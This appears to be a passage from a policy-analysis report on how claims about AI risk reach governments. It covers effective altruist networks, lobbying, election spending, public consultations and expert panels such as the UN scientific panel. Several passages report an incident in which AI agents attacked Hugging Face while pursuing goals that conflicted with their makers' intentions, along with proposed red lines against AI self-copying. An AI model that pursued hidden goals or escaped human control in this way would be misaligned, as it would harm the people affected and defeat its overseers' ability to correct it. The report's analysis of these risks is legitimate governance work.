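Several people around the taskforce had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has made AI risk one of its main causes. Effective altruist donors funded three of the four partner organisations that the taskforce announced in September. The three included the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, and ARC Evals, which later became METR. The main donor, Open Philanthropy, distributes money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In June, Matt Clifford, who was preparing the summit for Sunak, had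 told an effective altruism conference in London that people who cared about AI safety should consider working in government. He said most policymakers did not know the arguments about risk, but warned that exaggerating the risk of an apocalypse was usually a poor way to deal with policymakers.

Written proposals reached government through the same network. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank founded by former civil servants, worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI on a paper about regulating frontier models. The paper, whose co-authors included people at DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, explored licensing for the most powerful models. The think tank presented it at 10 Downing Street to the prime minister's special advisers on AI. Jess Whittlestone, the think tank's head of AI policy, advised several government teams informally while arranging to work for the government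 one day a week before the summit.

Mhairi Aitken, who studies AI ethics at the Alan Turing Institute, said the possibility of superintelligence had moved from the fringe of credible discussion to the centre within six months. She thought the attention to it was a dangerous distraction from AI's existing harms, and that the taskforce listened too much to industry and too little to the people AI affects. She also thought that talking about frontier models suited big technology companies, because only they build such models and the government would therefore need to involve them.

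The government denied that its policy was narrow and said Clifford did not belong to the core of the effective altruism movement. Haydn Belfield, who identifies as an effective altruist and worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, offered another explanation. Groups like his had petitioned the government for years, and he thought the world had got worse, not that the groups had become better at petitioning.

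Belfield has a good point. The same people had been making similar arguments long before 2023 with less success, so their connections alone can't explain the change. Powerful new models, the pause letter and the publicity around both gave ministers new reasons to listen. Sunak may also have wanted Britain to lead on an issue that other countries had neglected. But a minister who becomes worried about AI within a few weeks needs advice on what to do, and will tend to ask people his advisers already know. The network may have influenced the government's choice of solution more than its decision to act. That would explain why the government chose to test frontier models and hold an international summit on them instead of, for example, giving existing regulators more money to deal with biased software.

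As with Congress and Coxon's post, dated drafts would help distinguish between these explanations. They would show whether officials were already planning a safety summit when Sunak met the company heads in May.

Members of the network also disagreed with each other. Andrea Miotti, then at the AI safety company Conjecture and later the head of ControlAI, complained that many effective altruists had become subservient to the companies building AI. He and Aitken both feared industry influence, but for nearly opposite reasons. Miotti thought the danger of extinction was real and that the companies were adding to it.

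Effective altruists concerned with AI risk meet much of the definition of an epistemic community. Open Philanthropy paid for research, careers advisers steered graduates into AI policy, and an introductory course taught policy professionals about extreme risks. The taskforce advertised for staff on the movement's main web forum. People who meet through these institutions will often have read the same arguments and may depend on the same donor. A government should therefore look for outside checks on their claims before it counts their agreement as strong evidence. These ties don't make them wrong, since climate scientists also train together and read each other's work.

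### Staff whom outside organisations pay

Camp and colleagues' experiment suggests that legislators may trust a staffer more than a lobbyist who gives them the same facts. An organisation that wants its knowledge to reach policymakers therefore has a reason to help specialists become staff.

In the United States, TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices, usually for about a year. The Horizon Institute for Public Service also places fellows in Congress, as well as in federal agencies and think tanks. Both programmes pay their fellows, largely with money from philanthropic foundations, and Open Philanthropy has been a major funder of Horizon. In 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supported a group of AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed in Congress.

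Fellows do much the same work as other staff. They write memos, prepare questions for hearings, meet lobbyists and help to draft bills, but the member of Congress decides what to say and how to vote. A small change in a text can still matter. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees described a senior congressional aide who came to believe that the government should take catastrophic risk more seriously. The interviewee helped the aide change a few words in a directive, and a significant amount of money then went to research on the ethics of the subject. The interviewee said that the member of Congress neither understood the issue nor cared about it. He had done the persuading himself and had reason to remember it as a success, but his story describes a plausible way for a claim to affect spending without convincing a politician.

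Critics of the fellowships object that a donor with strong views about AI can help choose who advises Congress on it. A foundation that worries about extinction may favour applicants who share that worry, and a company may favour those who like its products. Fellows also know that they will soon need another job, perhaps at an organisation funded by the same donor. Horizon replies that it doesn't tell fellows what to think or which policies to support, and that fellows answer to the offices that host them. The programmes also bring AI expertise into government, which employs few people with advanced training in the field.

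The reply addresses direct instructions to fellows but not how fellows are selected. A programme that chose only people who already feared loss of control over AI could change the advice Congress receives without giving them any instructions. Researchers could test for this by comparing congressional offices that received a fellow with similar offices that asked for one but did not get one. They could look at which AI bills each group sponsored and whether any difference lasted after the fellow left.

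Luke Kemp, a researcher associated with the Cambridge centre, raised a related objection to the British secondments. He argued that the public cannot trust researchers to be objective regulators or scholars if they have deep connections to the bodies they are trying to regulate. Whittlestone also worried that AI companies dominated discussions of regulation, but concluded that governments needed more independent experts. Both positions leave governments short of independent experts, since most specialists who know frontier models well have worked for a developer, taken money from a donor or advised somebody who has.

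### Investors and executives around Trump

People who think the warnings are exaggerated have had at least as much personal access to government as the people who give them, especially in Donald Trump's second administration. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had raised money for Trump's campaign, became the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 and kept his position at his investment firm. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Marc Andreessen's firm, became a White House adviser on AI. Andreessen said in December 2024 that he had spent about half his time since the election at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's home in Florida. He later gained a formal role as a member of the President's science council.

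These men also broadly agree that AI will bring enormous benefits, that heavy regulation would protect large companies from new ones, and that the worse danger is China winning. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain rules that would favour it. The men also know one another through investment firms, podcasts and political fundraising. If a president hears the same opinion from Sacks, Krishnan and Andreessen, the three may not have reached it independently.

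Investors in one network may lose money if governments slow AI development, while people in the other who work for AI safety organisations may lose their salaries if donors stop believing in the danger. The investors usually have far more money at risk. These interests are a reason to check each network's claims, but they don't make the claims false. The strength of Andreessen's argument that AI has no wish to kill, for example, doesn't depend on what he has invested in.

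This network's influence is as hard to show as in the British case. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The Republican platform had promised in July 2024 to repeal the order, months before Trump appointed his new advisers, so the timing of the revocation doesn't show that they persuaded him. They may have helped to shape that promise as donors and supporters, or the party may have adopted it because it opposed regulation in general.

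Jensen Huang's dealings with Trump over chip exports show how hard it is to tell whether a private conversation changed policy. The administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025. Huang had argued that China would develop its own technology if it could not buy American chips. He met Trump in July, and within days Nvidia announced that the government would allow the sales. The timing is stronger evidence of influence than most, but officials also linked the decision to trade negotiations over Chinese rare earths, so both may have mattered.

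Some executives close to Trump tell politicians that the danger is imaginary, but Elon Musk, one of the president's closest allies in early 2025, told Ted Cruz that AI might destroy humanity. Politicians can also take in claims from outside their own social network. JD Vance, who had worked in venture capital, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. Three months later, he had read *AI 2027* and spoke of his worries.

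### Unofficial talks between Chinese and Western scientists

Scientists sometimes talk across borders when their governments are reluctant to. During the Cold War, Soviet and Western scientists discussed nuclear weapons at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have similarly brought Chinese and Western AI researchers together since October 2023, when they first met in England shortly before the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing, took part.

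At a second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without explicit human approval. Scientists can discuss such a rule without committing their governments to it, and those who advise officials can report what their foreign colleagues would accept. They can also tell those officials whether researchers in the other country take the danger seriously, which bears on the argument that any American restraint would only help China.

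Agreement among the scientists in these reports may overstate how worried their colleagues are, because the organisers invite people who are willing to discuss catastrophic risk. Chinese participants may also have less freedom to contradict their government in public. Some leading researchers in both countries agreed on the text of the red lines, but this does not show that either government would stop a company from crossing one.

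## Do these channels favour AI companies over everyone else?

AI companies have far more contact with officials than their critics do, and more money to spend on gaining access. But they do not all want the same policies. In the American elections of November 2026, a political network that wanted stricter AI rules appears to have outspent the main network that opposed such rules. Both networks relied largely on money from the technology industry.

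### Lobbying in Washington

Companies must disclose what they spend on lobbying the US government. From July to September 2026, Nvidia spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record for each, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Anthropic reported at least $50,000 for the same quarter of 2023, the year it first registered to lobby, so its spending has grown roughly fortyfold. It still spends less than half the $5.1 million that Meta spent in that quarter of 2023, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023).

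The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, put the three companies' total for the 2026 quarter at about $7.5 million, but the amounts in their filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference to Nvidia using the definition of lobbying in tax law while the other two use the one in lobbying law. The lower total is safer to quote, though it mixes the two definitions.

Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Some of these lobbyists presumably work on tax or trade and rarely mention AI.

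Spending totals also don't show what a company is lobbying for. Anthropic and Nvidia both lobby on export controls, but Anthropic wants to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, while Nvidia wants to sell them there. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says companies lobby as much to deter regulation as to win government support for the industry, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). But AI companies failed to persuade Congress to stop states from regulating AI, as Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026) notes.

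### Meetings in Brussels

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI between senior European Commission officials and outsiders in 2023 (*Byte by byte*, 2023). Companies and trade associations had 84 of them, seven times as many as civil society, which had 12. Academics had one. The count was published in November, so it can't cover the whole year. The industry total also includes all kinds of companies, not only AI developers, though Google alone had ten meetings.

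Members of the European Parliament divided their meetings a little more evenly. Of their 277 registered meetings on AI, 185 (about two-thirds) were with industry and about a tenth were with civil society.

The imbalance extends beyond AI. Euronews (2026) reported on research into lobbying across 16 Commission departments, including those for industry and climate, which found that 90 per cent of meetings involved corporate interests and 8 per cent involved civil society. AI developers may simply have the access that large companies usually get in Brussels.

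Counting meetings doesn't measure influence, but documents obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory give some idea of how companies used their access. Meta sent governments a 134-page table that proposed new wording for dozens of passages in the AI Act and justified each change. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts from the rules on foundation models. Few campaign groups could pay for work as detailed as Meta's.

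Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that negotiators severely weakened most of the binding duties on general-purpose models in December 2023 and left important safeguards to a voluntary code. American companies probably contributed to this, but France, Germany and Italy had also resisted the rules, partly because they wanted AI companies of their own.

### Two election networks

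The two main AI networks in the 2026 elections spent through super PACs. The figures in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, except for Amodei's donation, which comes from Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Well-known donors | Marc Andreessen; Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI ($25 million) | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic ($1 million) |
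| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41, with two races still undecided | 10 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Shortly before the election, Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Their biggest such bet, on the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina, failed (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

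The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost the Democratic primary in June. But Leading the Future also lost a planned second donation of $25 million, which Brockman withdrew after protests from OpenAI employees. Public First Action, the nonprofit in the rival network, said it had raised $20 million in ten days and attributed the surge to a backlash against such spending, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

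Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told reporters that "all the money" was on the side of no regulation. These figures contradict him and show how much the campaign for regulation depends on one AI company. Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million, which Anthropic (2026) says the group can't use to influence elections. The gift could still help the network's candidates if it frees other donors' money for campaigning.

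Voters can't fully trace either network's money. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Its nonprofit arm can also run issue advertisements without naming donors (HR NEWS, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, 2026).

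### What happens to comments from the public?

People who could never get a meeting with a minister can still answer a public consultation. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied consultations on open-weight models in the United States (326 submissions), responsible AI in Australia (510) and a national plan in Colombia (73). They listed the respondents and grouped them by each respondent's description of themselves or their organisation.

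The reported response rate of less than 1 per cent of each population is accurate but suggests far more participation than there was. One per cent of Americans would be more than three million people, and the 326 American comments amount to about one for every million. Australia had the highest response rate, with about one comment for every 50,000 people. Counting another 549 places at Australian roundtables and an online town hall would still leave participation there far below 1 per cent.

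Low participation matters more in a consultation than in a poll, because respondents choose themselves rather than being selected to resemble the population. In *Talking to a Brick Wall* (2025), an earlier study of the American consultation, Aaronson concluded that those who commented probably had a direct stake in whether AI models are open.

Companies were much less dominant in these consultations than in the Commission's meetings. They and their trade associations sent 12 per cent of the American comments and 30 per cent of the published Australian ones. Individuals sent 74 per cent of the American comments, so George Washington University's press release *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (2025) misleadingly attributes most submissions to academics, firms and policy insiders. That description fits Colombia better, since academics sent 57.5 per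 cent of the responses there and only one respondent counted as an individual.

The governments made it hard for non-specialists to respond to their consultations. The American agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. Colombia gave people just over a week to respond and published its draft only two days before the consultation opened.

Governments rarely showed what the comments had changed. An American official said his agency had "listened to concerns" without saying which, and the agency didn't explain in its final report how comments had influenced it. Colombia published its final plan six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure as the draft and no changes marked. The ministry later told the researchers that it had incorporated relevant contributions. Australia, by contrast, published a response that linked people's concerns to specific measures, including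 a temporary expert group to design safeguards for AI.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive, which seems harsh on Australia. A government may also use a comment without acknowledging it. But the commenter has no way to know, whereas a lobbyist with regular meetings can ask what happened to a proposal and try again.

### Does talk of extinction serve the industry?

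Some critics regard warnings of catastrophe as a kind of lobbying. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making. When scientists linked cigarettes to disease, tobacco companies said more research was needed. AI executives, he argues, instead draw attention to a possible future disaster, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it. David Sacks has also accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get favourable rules, but he wants less regulation, while AlgorithmWatch wants governments to regulate present harms.

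Critics suspect that a warning about AI risk advertises how powerful the product is, moves attention from present harms to future ones, and invites rules that large companies can afford to meet and small ones can't. They combine these claims into one argument, but any of them could be true without the others.

**Advertising.** Anthropic's announcement that Mythos was too good at hacking for general release also advertised it to customers as a very capable model. But fear is a risky way to sell something, because a reputation for dangerous products may attract investors but also gives governments a reason to intervene. Kayser-Bril himself observes that the nuclear industry always played down the danger of accidents. In June 2026 the American government stopped the launch of another Anthropic model, Fable, over cybersecurity concerns, according to PYMNTS. By election day, two-thirds of voters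 thought AI would do society more harm than good. Senator Jon Ossoff used the companies' warnings against them in his victory speech, accusing "tech titans" of building bunkers while warning of extinction.

Kayser-Bril notes that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks, and that in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement just before praising American companies' voluntary rules. Her speech shows that the subject had reached the top of the Commission, but not that it had drawn attention away from other risks, since she also promoted the AI Act, which deals with present harms such as discrimination as well. The experiments on extinction headlines also found no consistent fall in the public's concern about such harms.

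People outside the companies had already warned about advanced AI. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the ethics professor Thomas Metzinger asked the European Commission's expert group to draw red lines around artificial general intelligence, but the group did not take him seriously. Politicians paid much more attention in 2023, after the heads of AI companies had signed a warning. ChatGPT had also appeared by then, so the signatures can't explain the whole difference. Still, the episode suggests that companies have an advantage even when they warn that their own products are dangerous.

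Large AI companies seem to have wanted light rules for themselves more than heavy ones for others. If they had wanted strict rules as a barrier to competitors, they should have welcomed the European Parliament's proposals. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* describes how they instead called for regulation in public and resisted rules on foundation models in private. Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU, though he later withdrew the threat. In October 2023 Microsoft asked for rules that covered only the most capable models, which would have spared small developers.

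There is some evidence that regulation favours large companies. Cédric O, a former minister and an adviser to the French start-up Mistral, wrote that the proposed duties would in effect prevent Europeans from building large language models. He had an interest in saying so, but small companies do have fewer lawyers and testers to handle compliance.

Anthropic's record differs from Microsoft's. It supported California's SB 53, which requires AI companies with annual revenue above $500 million to publish their safety protocols, and opposed a plan to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. SB 53 would do little to hold back start-ups, because few of them earn that much. But Anthropic already published such protocols, so the law required little change from it. Its support for the law is good evidence that it will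 accept some binding rules, but weak evidence that it would accept expensive ones.

Many people who give the warnings have no AI model to sell. Yoshua Bengio is a university professor, and Jacob Coxon gave up equity when he left Anthropic. Companies could still benefit from what such people say, but a commercial motive can't explain why they say it. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives saw how well the message worked and kept using it than that they followed a secret plan. The message plausibly helped companies gain access to politicians, but it is much less plausible that it helped them on regulation, since they had to spend the autumn of 2023 fighting rules on their most advanced models.

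### How parties and donors filter claims

Access to legislators is of limited use if they dismiss a claim because of who makes it. In Jacobson and colleagues' survey of 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern.

Democratic and Republican legislators disagreed more about what to do and whom to consult than about risk. Among Democrats, 67 per cent supported formal government regulation, compared with only 38 per cent of Republicans. When legislators ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to them, Republicans placed private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did. Both parties ranked academics second, on average, for ethical and social questions. The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so each party's percentages could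 be off by 10 points or more. The difference over companies is more reliable than the small difference over risk.

Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can make AI a partisan issue: how people define the problem, which policy they propose, who speaks for it, and which existing policy area it becomes part of. In Idaho, supporters of a 2019 bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial first presented it partly as a protection against racial bias. After Republicans objected, the supporters emphasised transparency and dropped a requirement to show that the software was unbiased. The legislature passed the bill unanimously.

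Two Colorado bills suggest that the choice of witnesses matters too. In 2021, insurance associations opposed a bill on the use of AI in insurance, while civil rights and consumer groups supported it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics testified for a bill limiting facial recognition, and more Republicans voted for it. The bills dealt with different subjects, so the academics may not be the reason the second bill won more Republican votes.

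None of these bills addressed loss of control. Many of the proposed remedies for it involve a new agency or stronger federal powers, which could divide the parties, because Republicans in the survey were much less willing to expand the government's AI expertise.

Party leaders can make a claim partisan by attaching it to an opponent. When Reid Hoffman, a major Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys", Sacks replied that this was "all we needed to know". 404 Media reported that he also accused the company of using Democratic states to bring in "Woke AI" and regulation. A Republican who trusts Sacks has a reason to discount a warning from Anthropic's engineers before hearing their evidence. Democrats can just as easily discount a sceptic for advising Trump.

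Donors filter claims by helping to choose who holds office and by showing other politicians what opposition a position may provoke. A legislator who saw donors spend $8 million on defeating Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and nobody would know she had considered it. But donors can't rely on the politicians they help. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, and he then supported the kind of state regulation its funders oppose. Public First tries to keep regulation from becoming a Democratic cause by supporting Republicans as well, including Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, who has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks.

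Blocking AI regulation takes fewer allies than passing it. A federal law has to pass both chambers and avoid a presidential veto. Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the election that AI regulation also needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats won at least 56 seats, so they may need as many as four Republicans to pass an AI law, and companies that oppose it only have to keep them from getting those votes.

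## How do informal channels compare with formal advisory bodies?

Lobbyists, campaigners and reporters choose which experts a policymaker hears from. Formal advisory bodies have rules on membership and procedure that should produce more balanced advice. On AI risk, though, they have usually been slower than informal channels and have had less information about unreleased models. The bodies also depend partly on experts who sign open letters and give interviews.

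### How three formal bodies produce advice

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well safeguards work. The British government commissioned it and the UK AI Security Institute hosts its secretariat, according to a Chinese-language press release from the report's Office of the Chair, *2026 年《國際人工智能安全報告》勾勒快速變革與新興風險* (2026). Over 100 experts contributed, according to the English version, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

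A separate panel advises Bengio on the content. Its members are nominated by the 30 countries that Britain invited to the Bletchley summit, and by the EU, the OECD and the UN. They also promote the findings at home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. Canada nominated its chief science adviser, while Australia had not nominated anyone as of July 2025.

The first edition appeared in January 2025. The writers published an update that October because they thought AI was changing too fast for an annual report. The second edition followed on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India. It is 220 pages long and makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). By December 2026 it was ten months old, and had come out before both Anthropic's Mythos model and the attack on Hugging Face.

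The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI chooses its members more formally. Anyone could apply between 25 September and 31 October 2025. The UN's digital office and two UN agencies, the ITU and UNESCO, reviewed the candidates, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, then recommended 40 people to the General Assembly, which appointed them. Minkara gives their term as 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029.

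The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after its members took office. Maria Ressa, the co-chair, told reporters that a finding needed broad scientific consensus to be included, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). All 193 member states received the report before they met in Geneva the following week to discuss AI governance. The panel can publish short thematic briefs whenever it thinks necessary. It issued one on loss of control in September, and UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* lists another in November. The next annual report is due for a meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

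Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) is a useful national example because the COVID-19 pandemic tested it severely. It belongs to a larger system under the government's chief scientific adviser, whose office advises the prime minister. SAGE had several expert groups, including SPI-B, which dealt with behaviour. Policymakers sent questions to SPI-B, its members sent their answers to SAGE, SAGE advised the government, and ministers made the decisions. At first the government did not publish SAGE's membership or the details of its meetings (Nature, 2024).

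### The main differences

The table compares such bodies with the two broad kinds of informal channel.

| | Formal advisory bodies | Press and public commentary | Briefings and personal networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Weeks for a short brief, months or longer for a full report | Hours or days | Hours or weeks |
| Access to unpublished company knowledge | Usually limited to what companies and evaluators disclose | Occasional, through leaks and resignations | Potentially the best, but hard for others to check |
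| Breadth of expertise | Often many countries and disciplines | Wide, but favours famous people and conflict | Depends on whom the policymaker knows |
| Disagreement | Members look for wording that most can accept | Opponents argue in public | The policymaker may hear only one side |
| Disclosure of interests | Often compulsory, though not always public | Varies by author and outlet | Usually voluntary |
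| Public record | Published reports, but often no record of the discussion | The published text | Often none |
| Uptake | Governments receive the advice officially but need not use it | Strong evidence of attention, weak evidence of new laws | Some measured effects on support for bills |

The UN panel's clearest advantage is its breadth. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists a physicist, a philosopher, a specialist in children's rights and experts in health among its members. Few politicians have personal networks that wide. But a broad panel can still be weak on a narrow question, because only some of its members will know much about how frontier developers train their models.

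According to the July report, most countries, including many advanced economies, also lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. Business Standard's *Why United Nations wants stronger global oversight as AI evolves rapidly* adds that governments depend on whatever developers choose to disclose about their own safety tests. Members of a panel without inspection powers can judge the published evidence better than most ministers can, but they cannot order a company to disclose more.

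### The UN brief on the Hugging Face attack

The panel's first thematic brief shows how quickly a formal body can respond. The panel published an "advance unedited version" on 21 September 2026 so that the brief would be available while world leaders were in New York. This was 67 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack and 26 days after METR reported on it. Two months is fast for a group of 40 experts, but Jacob Coxon's resignation thread led members of Congress to make proposals within a day, almost two weeks before the brief came out.

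The delay gave the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI time to explain more carefully what the attack meant. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio named three conditions for loss of control: an AI system must have a goal that conflicts with its makers' intentions, be able to pursue it, and operate somewhere that lets it do so. He said all three had come together in a real system. The panel separated its findings about the attack from its discussion of what more capable agents might do later. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as a reason to think people would stay in charge.

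Much of the evidence in the UN panel's brief came from outside the panel. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* repeats the brief's figures for the agents and their messages, which METR, a nonprofit, had already published. The panel therefore relied on the access that OpenAI had given METR. Guterres encouraged experts from frontier developers and AI safety institutes to engage with the panel, which suggests that he also thought it needed their help.

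Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated the attack mainly as a failure to align a model, when it should have focused on OpenAI's poor oversight and on corporate liability. They also ask why the panel chose this incident for its first brief.

The criticism is partly fair. The panel acknowledged in its press release that the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. But it said the "more insidious and grave concern" was that training might give agents goals of their own. This ranking matters for policy because a legislator who thinks security was the main problem can use existing negligence law, while one who thinks training was the problem may want new rules on how companies build models. Experts on a formal body can frame an issue just as journalists do, even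 when their mandate forbids them to recommend a policy.

### What happens to disagreement?

The UN set up the panel to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus. In the July report, members affirmed "broad" agreement with the findings, and according to its disclaimer, nobody had to endorse every point. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that this smooths over the disagreement instead of showing it.

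Consensus wording can hide how much a panel's members disagree and how large they think a risk is. Suppose that 20 of the 40 members put the chance of losing control of AI within ten years at 1 per cent, and the other 20 put it at 20 per cent. All 40 could accept the sentence "control is not guaranteed", which is how Ressa summed up one of the panel's conclusions for reporters. The sentence would be just as true if all 40 put the chance at 50 per cent. A minister deciding how much to spend on the problem would learn more from the two estimates and the members' reasons for them.

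Informal channels show more of the range of opinion on AI risk than formal advisory bodies do. Ramez Naam and Zvi Mowshowitz, for example, have published opposite interpretations of similar evidence on AI progress, and anyone can compare their arguments. But readers need time and some technical knowledge to do so, and a politician with neither may choose the conclusion that suits her. Formal bodies that require consensus tend to exclude strong claims on either side. A panel is unlikely to say that extinction is probable, or that the danger is imaginary, if a substantial minority of its members disagree.

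Some formal bodies have tried to present disagreement more clearly. Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, told Nature that her academy was moving from seeking consensus in its reports to setting out policy options, with the research evidence on the advantages and disadvantages of each. This suits questions where experts agree on the facts but prefer different policies. Experts also dispute the facts about loss of control over AI, so a list of options would have to show which forecasts each option depends on.

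### The same experts inside and outside official bodies

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. He also signed the 2023 pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction. In an interview about the second edition of the safety report, he argued, speaking for himself rather than as chair, that an international agreement on AI was in countries' rational interest, according to Transformer. A minister who reads both official reports and the interview hears from the same person three times. Bengio's many colleagues on both bodies can disagree with him, which makes the reports better evidence than his opinion alone, but agreement among the three sources should still count for less because he contributed to all of them.

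Company employees also sit on the UN panel. They include Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Silvio Savarese of Salesforce and Andrei Neznamov of Sberbank. The UN's list shows no members affiliated with OpenAI or Anthropic, so the panel that assessed OpenAI's failure included employees of OpenAI's competitors but none from OpenAI. There is no sign that this affected the brief, but readers can't tell whether those members helped to write it or stood aside, which they would also want to know about a newspaper article.

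Panel members must disclose their interests, but the July report contained no individual declarations. According to Tucker and colleagues, it named the panel's donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions. Their own article, an informal publication, was more open in one respect, since Virginia Dignum disclosed that she had served on the UN body that proposed the panel, and the editors disclosed that their website had received money from Omidyar.

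Research also reaches official documents through intermediaries. For figures on the pace and cost of AI development, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites METR's results page and several publications by Epoch AI, neither of which is a university or a scientific journal. Its reference list also includes a company communication from OpenAI, news reports and the October 2025 update to Bengio's other report. Tucker and colleagues see a contradiction in the panel warning about developers assessing their own systems while basing many of its claims about AI's capabilities on evidence from developers and groups close to them. The panel may have had little choice, since few other organisations produce such figures.

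A reference list can help trace how research enters government, but it shows only what the writers chose to cite, which may differ from what changed their minds. One list also can't establish which intermediaries matter most across governments. For that, researchers would have to count citations in many countries' AI strategies, laws and official reports, and separate documents that use a finding from those that only mention it. The count would still miss advice given in conversation.

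Even official advisers often work through conversation, so a formal appointment makes it clear who the adviser is but doesn't necessarily create a record of the advice. Solly Zuckerman, Britain's first chief scientific adviser, would reportedly arrive during a crisis, give his advice and leave no trace of his involvement. In a Finnish trial, scientists confidentially reviewed early drafts of government policies, which the trial's coordinator considers one of its most promising methods. Mobolaji Oladoyin Odubanjo of the Nigerian Academy of Science told Nature that African policymakers depend more on personal relationships than those in richer regions do, though this is changing as more countries establish academies.

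### Reports need people to carry them

In Rice University's *Why governments need science advice*, Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, estimates that writing reports is "probably about 10% of the work". The rest, she says, is taking each report to the people who should use it, because senior officials can't read everything that reaches their desks. Her estimate shows how much an experienced adviser depends on personal contact. She recalls that she and her colleagues had to keep pressing the government on climate change before it adopted a national scenario for adapting to a warmer future.

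Both AI reports also needed publicity. Members of the safety report's advisory panel promote it in their own countries, and Ressa presented the UN report at a press conference, where she told reporters that the world could "no longer say we did not know". Most policymakers probably learned of the findings from news coverage like this rather than from the reports themselves, so journalists had some control over which findings policymakers noticed.

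The UN brief reached New York in a week when executives and scientists were already talking to diplomats. The Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reported that Sam Altman, whose company had caused the incident, was due to speak to the Security Council a few days later. Bengio also attended a council meeting on AI that week. A diplomat who was worried afterwards could have been responding to the brief, to either man or to months of headlines.

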